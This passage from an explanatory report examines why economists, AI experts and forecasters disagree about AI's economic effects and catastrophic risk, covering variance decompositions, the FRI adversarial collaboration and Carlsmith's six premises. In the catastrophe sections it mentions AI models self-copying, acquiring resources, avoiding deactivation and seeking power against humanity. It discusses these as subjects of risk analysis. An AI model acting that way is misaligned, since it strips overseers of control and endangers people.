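| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% |

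AI experts and economists give rapid AI progress almost the same probability, but AI experts expect it to produce nearly two percentage points more growth from 2045 to 2049 than economists do. This is hard to reconcile with Cunningham's claim, although the groups are small and forecasts vary far more within each group than between them.

### Dividing up the variance

Karger and colleagues use a variance decomposition to measure disagreement among individuals. The decomposition described earlier separated each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people. This one also separates differences within a scenario from differences across scenarios, which gives four parts.

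The calculation requires each person's probability for the rapid scenario and the range of outcomes they expect with and without it. Respondents gave ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast, so Karger and colleagues work out what each person must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They exclude people for whom no consistent answer exists, which removed 7% of the economists' forecasts for 2030 growth.

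They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters, A and B, who predict growth in 2030.

| | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.0%, give or take 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 6.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.4%, give or take 0.6 |

The "give or take" figures are standard deviations. A and B expect similar outcomes in each scenario, but A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does.

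The first step is to pool their views, which gives an average probability of rapid progress of 25%. A's growth forecast for that scenario gets four times the weight of B's, because A gives the scenario four times the probability. The pooled forecast is therefore 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. For the other scenarios, the same method gives 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%. The gap between the two pooled forecasts is 5.36 points.

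The four parts are then:

1. **Uncertainty within a scenario.** Even if A and B knew which scenario would occur, each would still be unsure about growth. The average variance is 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
2. **Disagreement within a scenario.** If progress is rapid, A expects 8% and B expects 6%; otherwise they expect 2.0% and 2.4%. The variance between their forecasts is 0.64 in the first case and 0.038 in the second, and 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 = 0.19.
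3. **Uncertainty across scenarios.** Neither knows which scenario will occur. The variance, *p* × (1 − *p*), is 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B, or 0.165 on average. Multiplying by the square of the gap converts this into growth: 0.165 × 5.36² = 4.74.
4. **Disagreement across scenarios.** A's 40% and B's 10% each lie 15 points from their average, and 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65.

The total is 6.05. The first and third parts measure how unsure each person is, so we can find out what people disagree about by comparing the second with the fourth. For A and B, disagreement across scenarios is more than three times as large as disagreement within them, so Cunningham would be right about this pair.

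He would be wrong about the real economists.

| Part of the variance | A and B | Economists: growth, 2030 | Economists: workforce participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty across scenarios | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement across scenarios | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists' disagreement about what growth in 2030 would be within a given scenario is about fifty times as large as their disagreement about which scenario will occur. Disagreement within scenarios is also the larger of the two for all four groups and for every outcome to which Karger and colleagues applied the method. The same holds when they pool economists with AI experts, where the figures are 15.5% for disagreement within scenarios and 0.4% for disagreement about which scenario will occur.

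Most of the variance in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty, not from disagreement among them. For growth in 2030, that uncertainty accounts for more than four-fifths of the variance. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that hundreds of economists publicly admitted in July that they find it extraordinarily hard to anticipate what AI will do next.

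Disagreement matters much more for workforce participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. For 2050, the median economist expects 58.3% overall and 55% if AI progress is rapid. The 39.7% in the table corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.2 points between economists assuming the same scenario. In today's US population, that is around 11 million people.

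### Why disagreement about AI progress counts for so little

Despite the 0.3% figure, economists disagree about how fast AI will improve. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect similar growth in every scenario.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much depends on this. As in the example, disagreement across scenarios is the variance of people's probabilities multiplied by the square of the gap in growth. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, which suggests a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. For the gap, take their median forecasts of 3.3% growth if progress is rapid and 2.5% overall. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, growth in the other scenarios has to average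 about 2.4%, so the gap is 0.9 points. Then

0.10² × 0.9² = 0.008

The total variance is 2.23, so this is 0.4% of it, close to the published 0.3%.

If the same economists, with the same probabilities, thought rapid progress would add 15 points to growth, disagreement about AI progress would contribute 0.10² × 15² = 2.25 to the variance, more than the entire variance today. That is about six times the 0.36 that currently comes from disagreement within scenarios, so Cunningham would be right. The two would be equal if the economists expected rapid progress to add about six points. Even at 15 points, disagreement about progress would be only about 8% of the new total, because each economist's own uncertainty about the scenario would grow even more. The calculation uses medians where it should use averages. It also holds disagreement within scenarios fixed, although people who considered 15 extra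 points possible would probably disagree more about effects too.

So the 0.3% depends on the belief that even very capable AI would add less than a percentage point to growth by 2030. AI timelines make little difference to the growth forecasts of people who share that belief, but timing may be the most important disagreement among people who expect AI to transform the economy if it arrives.

Cunningham compared economists with AI insiders, whereas the main decomposition looks at differences among economists. This partly reconciles the two findings, because economists can disagree with each other about one thing and with AI insiders about another.

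But his explanation can't be complete even for the difference between the populations. An economist who became certain of rapid progress, and changed no other belief, would raise her growth forecast from about 2.5% to 3.3% or 3.5%. That adds at most one point, while the insiders' range begins at three. To reach that range, she would also have to change her mind about what AI does to an economy, or come to believe that AI will go well beyond the rapid scenario.

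In a shorter version of the survey, computer scientists thought rapid AI progress was less likely than economists did, but expected more growth from it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered this version in February 2026. Its 51 computer scientists gave rapid progress a median probability of 15%, compared with 20% among its 54 economists. If progress is rapid, the median computer scientist expected growth of 5% a year from 2025 to 2029, while the median economist expected 3%. Both groups are small, and Karger and colleagues did not run the decomposition on these results.

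Cunningham's best defence is that insiders are imagining more capable AI than the rapid scenario describes. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at *most* mental and physical tasks. In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), a draft essay, Cunningham admits that he had never really asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can, and he answers that "things would go bananas". The difference between most and all could be enormous, because essential tasks that still need people would hold growth back. An economist could therefore forecast 3.5% growth for the rapid scenario and still agree with Cunningham about the more extreme one, which the survey didn't ask about.

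The people Cunningham had in mind may also be missing from the data, since Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views in the industry. They also cap growth at 10% when they calculate variances, so that a few outliers don't dominate, although some experts forecast well above that. With this cap, nobody's answers can show a gap of 15 points. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who answered the panel's version, forecast growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of less than 11%. Readers can't tell from the median of 2.5% that anyone holds such a view, and the variance calculations would count the 32% forecast as 10%.

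### What counts as disagreement about effects

The 16.1% may also be too high because, as Karger and colleagues point out, each scenario bundles many abilities together. Two economists can both assume rapid progress while one imagines very capable software but clumsy robots and the other imagines both working well. If they then forecast different growth, the decomposition counts this as disagreement about economics, even though they are picturing different AI. The researchers think the problem is limited because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, towards faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

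The scenarios are also coarse. In the rapid scenario, one person may assume AI that barely meets the threshold, while another assumes AI that goes far beyond it. The decomposition again counts any difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. This could matter a good deal in the rapid scenario because it has no upper limit.

The researchers are also concerned that the survey displayed historical data prominently next to the questions. Someone who has just seen decades of growth between 0% and 5% may hesitate to forecast 12%. This anchoring would pull the forecasts for all the scenarios towards the past and so towards each other. Because the calculation squares the gap between scenarios' forecasts, halving that gap would cut disagreement across scenarios to a quarter.

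The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the "2030" growth figure is the average for 2025 to 2029. If AI reaches the rapid scenario's level only in late 2030, it can affect growth in those earlier years mainly through earlier models and the building of data centres. The growth figures for the different scenarios were therefore almost bound to be close.

The 2050 questions allow plenty of time for economic effects to appear but, like the expert panel's long-range questions, they don't specify AI's abilities after 2030. The share of disagreement about workforce participation that falls within scenarios rises from 11.6% for 2030 to 39.7% for 2050, and some of that increase is probably disagreement about AI progress after 2030.

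The two horizons have different weaknesses, so similar results at both are stronger evidence than either alone. For growth from 2045 to 2049, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 19.4% of the variance, and disagreement across scenarios still accounts for 0.3%. If the across-scenario share were low at the earlier horizon only because AI had had little time to spread, it should have risen with another twenty years.

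Even within a scenario, economists' growth forecasts can differ for reasons unrelated to AI, such as their views on immigration, retirement or trade wars. For 2025 to 2029, the middle half of economists expect growth between 1.5% and 2.2% in the slow scenario, where AI should make the least difference, and between 2.9% and 4.5% in the rapid scenario. The second range is more than twice as wide. Ordinary economic disagreements would exist in both scenarios, so much of the extra width probably comes from disagreement about AI.

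These problems seem too small to overturn a ratio of fifty to one among these economists, but they make it much less certain that all the disagreement within scenarios is about how an economy responds to AI, especially for 2050. A better test would describe AI at the date of the forecast, say in 2045, ask separately about software and robots, and include a scenario in which AI can do everything.

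### Three assumptions to check against data

"The economic effects of AI" is still a very broad subject of disagreement. In AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), Anton Shenk puts the gap between the highest and lowest growth forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. He traces the gap to three narrower questions and suggests data that could answer each one.

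| Question | If growth stays modest | If growth explodes | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks can AI automate? | Only easy ones | Gradually harder ones | Wages in different occupations |
| Will institutions slow adoption? | Yes, through regulation, licensing and liability | Only for a while, because profits attract investment | Adoption in regulated fields such as health care |
| Can AI automate innovation? | No, so the economy gets a one-time boost | Yes, so growth keeps accelerating | Patents per research dollar, success of drug trials |

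The first disagreement, between Acemoglu and Korinek, is about what makes a task hard for AI. Acemoglu calls a task easy if success is simple to measure and the way to achieve it is clear, as with transcribing a recording. He considers diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers hard because success depends on context and may not show for years, so AI has no clear signal to learn from and can only imitate the average person. He expects workers to move into hard tasks, where AI helps little, as it takes over the easy ones. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to do harder tasks as developers use more computing power. Acemoglu's resulting forecast is 0.71% in total over ten years, while Korinek's is 18% per year. Their yearly rates are therefore about 250 times apart, rather than the 25 times Shenk reports.

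Shenk contrasts the OECD with Goldman Sachs on adoption. The OECD stresses obstacles much like those Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If fields such as health care resist automation while everything else gets cheaper, they take up a growing share of the economy, and overall productivity grows slowly, however fast it grows in other fields. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The optimists reply that businesses will find ways around obstacles when there is enough money to be made, and that AI can do some of the compliance work.

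The third question matters most for explosive growth. Electricity and computers made people richer, but growth then steadied because new ideas still depended on the number of human researchers. If AI can do research, that limit disappears, and research can expand as fast as companies can add computing power. Growth would keep accelerating if research expands faster than new ideas become harder to find. Shenk's test is whether research output starts to rise with computing power instead of with the number of scientists.

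These questions fall on both sides of Cunningham's line between capability and consequences. Which tasks AI can do is a question about capability, and how institutions respond is a question about consequences. Automated innovation involves both, since AI must be able to do research and the economy must be able to turn the results into growth.

In May 2026 Shenk judged that the sceptics were "winning on points". AI use was below 10% in most sectors, wage gaps between occupations weren't narrowing, and scientific productivity showed no upturn. The point about scientific productivity looks less secure now that AI has solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. But mathematics needs no laboratories or clinical trials, so we would expect automated research to show results there first.

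Wages are poor evidence of what AI can do, because they also depend on how readily employers let it do the work. If nurses' and teachers' pay holds up, the reason may be that AI can't do their jobs, or that hospitals and schools are slow to let it. Tests such as the Remote Labor Index are better evidence of ability.

The argument about jobs splits along similar lines. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes three camps. The "patient" expect the limits of current technology to hold back progress, and they expect unreliable systems and the difficulty of reorganising work to slow adoption. The "excited" expect AI to create so much wealth that demand for human-centred work grows and new jobs appear. The "alarmed" fear that AI will take over entire jobs and that competition from companies built around AI will speed up layoffs. A run of much better models would weaken the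 patient camp's view of the technology. It would do little to settle the argument between the excited and the alarmed, who both expect powerful AI but disagree about its effect on demand for workers.

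## What divides people who disagree about catastrophe?

Economists who disagree about the effects of rapid AI progress mostly differ by a few percentage points of growth, but forecasts of existential catastrophe can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of that range to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. A journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

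Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. All eleven had put the risk of human extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Many came recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant met an opponent on a video call and tried to summarise the other's view.

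At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. These are the same figures as in the disagreement Lohn analysed. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The most worried sceptic (2%) was still below the least worried concerned participant (2.4%).

Much of this small movement had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave that reaction as a reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. These three had become more hopeful that a response was feasible.

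Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In a survey at the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is.

### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes, and four that each took about an hour. Nearly all the questions concern events by 2030. Participants gave the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

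They scored each question in two ways. Its *value of information* is how much one person can expect to change her mind when she learns the answer. Its *value of discrimination* is how much closer two people can expect their views to become once both know the answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues invent an example of a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. They differ because Bob thinks there is a 44% chance of that growth and Alice thinks there is a 1% chance. By the end of 2030 they will know whether it happened and will agree almost completely, much as Ana and Cleo would once the capability arrived.

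No real question came close to this. The best was whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median pair of opponents on this question were a sceptic and a concerned participant, with the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap (points) |
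|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To weight the two possible gaps, the researchers combine Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% into a single probability of 22.17%, using the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then

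0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7

The published figure is 21.5, about 5% less than today's gap. It differs from 21.7 apparently because the researchers score disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then convert the result to points.

Blake and Yael's expected gap shrinks slightly, and only because Yael thinks the discovery is more likely than Blake does, so she would have more to reconsider if 2030 passed without it. If they gave the discovery the same probability, their expected gap in points would stay the same, because an overall forecast is the average of the conditional ones. They will still disagree by 19 or 30 points, depending on what the evaluators find, because they draw such different conclusions from the same result.

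Sceptics must also think it unlikely that their estimates will rise much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found these abilities, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that they will.

The table sorts some of the questions by component. Each pair of figures lists the concerned group's median first, then the sceptics'. The last column shows the expected change in disagreement for the median pair of opponents.

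| Event by 2030 | Component | Chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if not | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find self-copying and related abilities | Capability | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% | −5.4% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | Capability | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.1% | +1.6% |
| US economy grows 4% a year | Consequence | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% | −0.1% |
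| AI kills people in two incidents, the second larger | Consequence | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | 23.4% / 0.1% | +0.9% |
| US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | Response | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% | 21% / 0.1% | 0% |
| International pause on AI research for six months | Response | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | 21.8% / 0.1% | +1.5% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Response | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 23.8% / 0.1% | +2.0% |

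Solving alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, would cut the concerned group's median estimate of the risk by more than nine-tenths and leave the sceptics' median unchanged. Whether technical safety work succeeds is therefore a crux only for the concerned group. The two groups also disagreed sharply about whether the US will require testing, but neither expected the answer to change its view of the risk. The sceptics expected faster progress in mathematics than the concerned group did. Judging by these answers, AI's mathematical results in 2026 would have done little to bring the two sides together.

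The individual numbers are fragile. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about deadly incidents, their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the incidents happened was 37%, compared with 17% in the version that took an hour. Most participants treated each event as evidence about the world in 2030, so the figures for a pause don't show how much a pause would reduce the risk. Nobody forecast combinations of events, which might bring the groups closer than any single event would.

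### Agreement on powerful AI, disagreement on what follows

Both groups thought "powerful AI" would very probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues define powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

If an AI catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's final estimate by its probability of powerful AI gives its probability of catastrophe once powerful AI exists. This rough calculation, which is not in the report, gives 0.12 / 0.90, or 0.13%, for the sceptics and 20 / 0.88, or 23%, for the concerned. The second figure is about 170 times the first, almost the same as the ratio between the final estimates, so on this measure capability accounts for none of the disagreement.

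But the groups differed widely on when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. Participants gave the year by which they expected to agree that this had happened and that AI had at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

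Some of the sceptics' reasons for this delay concern capability. They expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of important tasks that AI still couldn't do, as with driverless cars. Other reasons concern adoption or deliberate restraint. The median sceptic saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The wording was also ambiguous. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that really represented their interests. So the 405-year gap can't be read as a disagreement about technology alone.

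The groups' estimates were closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives much worse.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

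Many sceptics think AI could go badly wrong, but later and usually without killing everyone. The two sides disagreed most about the chance that AI systems will deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, which the concerned group put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%. For extinction through people's misuse of AI, their estimates were 0.5% and 0.03% respectively.

The two groups made very different economic forecasts, but participants disagreed about what fast growth would imply about the danger. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger. Eight thought it would be a sign of less, since it might mean that people had learned to control very capable systems. The other four would not have changed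 their estimates.

### Sorting the four drivers

Rosenberg and colleagues use the written arguments to identify four long-run drivers of the disagreement. They don't assign these drivers to components or measure how much each contributes.

| Driver | Component | Why this is debatable |
|---|---|---|
| How long until AI far surpasses people in every relevant domain | Capability | Sceptics also cite slow adoption |
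| How often AI systems develop goals that could lead to extinction | Consequence | Better training might change the goals |
| Whether killing everyone remains difficult | Consequence | It depends partly on what weapons AI can invent |
| How well society responds to the danger | Response | Some sceptics treat a good response as the normal course of events |

The concerned group's argument about goals relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and freedom from interference. An AI system might therefore harm people without wanting to. Sceptics reply that there is little evidence for this theoretical possibility, that deception and violence have serious drawbacks as strategies, and that systems trained on human data will probably pick up human values. This driver falls under consequences because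 it concerns default behaviour, but people who disagree about whether ordinary commercial training will remove dangerous goals could reasonably place it differently.

Sceptics also think extinction would be physically difficult to cause. One mentioned Iqaluit, a small Canadian city reachable only by air or sea, and another the millions of subsistence farmers in Papua New Guinea. Concerned participants answered that a superintelligent AI could first reshape the world so that fewer people were out of reach, and that it might find methods nobody has imagined. This disagreement explains part of the gap between the groups. When participants forecast whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 1% among sceptics and 32% among concerned participants. The ratio between the groups falls from about 170 to 32, which is still very large.

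On responses, the sceptics expected early accidents to provoke strong countermeasures, and one compared humanity to an immune system. The concerned group pointed to the world's record on climate change and nuclear weapons, and to the pressure on companies to take risks before a competitor does. One sceptic noticed that his optimism depended partly on other people's alarm, because he thought that the more safety researchers worry, the more progress they will make and the lower the risk will be. If he is right, part of the gap between his estimate and theirs comes from his counting on their work to lower the risk, rather than from a disagreement about the danger.

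Two of the four drivers fall mainly under consequences, but that count doesn't show how much of the disagreement each driver explains. Both sides give powerful AI a 90% chance, which suggests that their disagreement about capability is mainly about how quickly AI would then go from being better than people at most mental work to being better at everything.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Assigning a probability to each step of a written argument makes it easier to locate a disagreement. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. The components and the last column are additions to Carlsmith's argument.

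| Premise | Probability | Running product | Component | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 65% | Capability | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% | Consequence (adoption) | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Response (efficacy), partly consequence | 12.8% |
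| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Consequence | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Consequence, partly response | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Value judgement | 5.4% |

Premise 3 is the hardest to place. It is mostly a question of efficacy, because it concerns the difficulty of a technical task, and Carlsmith's doubts are largely about whether developers can train dangerous tendencies out of a system or limit its opportunities. But it also involves adoption, because it concerns which systems companies will find tempting to deploy. Premises 4 and 5 involve responses too. He gives premise 4 only 65%, partly because he expects earlier, smaller failures to serve as warnings, and his 40% for premise 5 allows for the possibility that governments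 and companies regain control.

The last column shows which premises leave the most room for a higher estimate. Someone who became certain of the first premise and changed nothing else would go from 5.1% to 7.9%. Certainty about premise 3 or premise 5 would instead raise the estimate to 12.8%. No single premise can raise it to 20%, the median in the concerned group, so anyone who starts from these numbers and reaches 20% must disagree with at least two of them. Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022, which is more than a change of mind about capability alone could explain.

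There is no such limit on how far a single premise can lower the estimate, because one very low probability makes the whole product tiny. A reader who accepted every other figure but gave premise 3 or premise 5 a probability of 1% would get 0.13%, almost the same as the sceptics' median. The comparison is loose, since the adversarial collaboration used a later date and a narrower definition of catastrophe. Still, the sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% probability, which suggests that the first premise doesn't account for most of the gap.

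Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. Using low and high values for the premises, he gets an overall probability from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

### Does multiplying bias the answer?

Some critics think any argument of this form will produce too low a number. People hesitate to give a premise 95% or 99%, so every extra premise lowers the product too much. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to 35%. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. When they consider premise 5, they should picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and where further failure may be much more likely than it seems today. Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

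Carlsmith accepts all three points to some degree. Because of the last one, he treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. He mainly replies that a shorter argument can hide necessary steps, so a direct guess isn't automatically better. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he concedes, this is weak evidence because he already had the six-premise version in mind. The number of steps is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses closely related claims but adds a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

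This dispute took a deeper form in the adversarial collaboration, where several sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Two people who start from these different assumptions can be equally unsure about every step and still give very different probabilities of extinction. Suppose there are four steps, each with a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of extinction is about 6% if extinction requires all four steps, and about 94% if survival does.

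The choice between these pictures depends on whether one failure, such as developers never finding a reliable way to align very capable systems, leads to disaster by itself or only if several other things also go wrong. In Carlsmith's argument, other things must also go wrong, because premises 4 and 5 come after that failure. A pessimist who expects disaster to follow almost automatically should give those two premises probabilities close to 1, and can then use the same six steps without bias.

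### What podcast guests disagree about

Both the collaboration and Carlsmith's report depend on people willing to put numbers on their beliefs. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead analyses ordinary conversation in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. Guests include AI researchers, company founders and critics of the industry.

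Language models do most of the analysis. At each stage, two models work separately, and a third compares their results and makes the final decision. The models first summarise what each guest said about AI's effects. Then they break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They label each premise as a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition, or a value judgement.

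Next, the models pair every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one and look for premises that can't both be true. If settling one conflict would make another disappear, only the first counts as a *root*. For existential risk, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs.

Disagreements about values can be common simply because people talk about values a lot. Koçak and colleagues allow for this by comparing each type's share of the root conflicts with its share of all the premises in the same arguments. The table gives the share of conflicts, with the share of premises in brackets. For values in the companionship debate, the first figure covers all conflicts, not only root conflicts.

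| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Present or past fact | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Value judgement | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

Guests' disagreements about existential risk are mostly about forecasts and about causes and effects. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain dangerous ones, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a mistake that humanity can make only once.

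Values and definitions matter more in the debate about AI companionship. Eugenia Kuyda argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the reductions she has measured, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is as good as comfort from a person, and more evidence on loneliness wouldn't settle that. Cause and effect is still the largest category of disagreement, and the extra weight of values and definitions is not statistically significant, because the comparison covers only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

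To check the method, two doctoral students extracted arguments by hand from summaries of 30 guests' views, then reviewed the arguments the models had extracted from the same summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. This supports the extraction stage, but it doesn't test whether the summaries were faithful to the conversations, or whether the models correctly identified and labelled the conflicts, on which the main result depends.

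The labels also don't correspond to the three components. "Superintelligence will emerge gradually" is a forecast about capability, while "AI will create more jobs than it destroys" is a forecast about consequences. A causal claim might be about the harm a system does or about how well a safeguard works. The study is good evidence that, at least among guests on this podcast, arguments about extinction are mostly not about values, but it can't show which component matters most.

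### Values, worldviews and trust

Answers from the adversarial collaboration also suggest that values play a small part. Several sceptics found their own estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. Carlsmith gives 95% to the premise in his argument that is closest to a pure value judgement, that losing control of the future to AI would be a catastrophe, so it hardly affects his overall estimate. Someone who thought AI systems would build a good future without us might give that premise a much lower probability.

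The two groups differed in what they counted as good evidence. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate predictions usually fail. Concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. They were also more willing to trust a multi-step theoretical argument, while sceptics wanted to see the danger demonstrated. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that humanity will live safely alongside something smarter than itself.

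This affected whom they trusted. For each group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people who reason as its members do would change their minds. For the concerned, these people were five named alignment researchers. If at least three of them said they had halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues don't think this is simple deference. If people whose judgement you respect have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince you too.

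The same person can take an argument for catastrophe seriously and still distrust predictions of that kind. Carlsmith builds a six-step argument, then admits to a background sense that visions of the future "of this type" will generally be wrong. He also suspects that his judgement is distorted because most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

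A worldview of this kind can lead two people to different estimates of the overall risk even when they agree on the component questions. On one call, Blake told a concerned participant with the alias Wesley that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and that he didn't know whether anyone would invent better ones in time. Wesley largely agreed, but couldn't understand how Blake then arrived at a risk of about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of his probability for developments nobody had thought of. Wesley accepted that the future would be full of surprises, but asked why 99% of them should leave humans fine. Neither of them could think of an event by 2030 that would settle that question.

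## What happens when one risk is followed through all three?

Blake and Wesley couldn't find a test for a catastrophe that could have any cause. A narrower risk is easier to divide into separate questions, and researchers have done this most fully for the possibility that AI will help someone cause an epidemic. They asked forecasters when AI would match experts on a test of practical virology, how much it would help beginners in a real laboratory, and how much safeguards would lower the risk. The first two questions now have answers.

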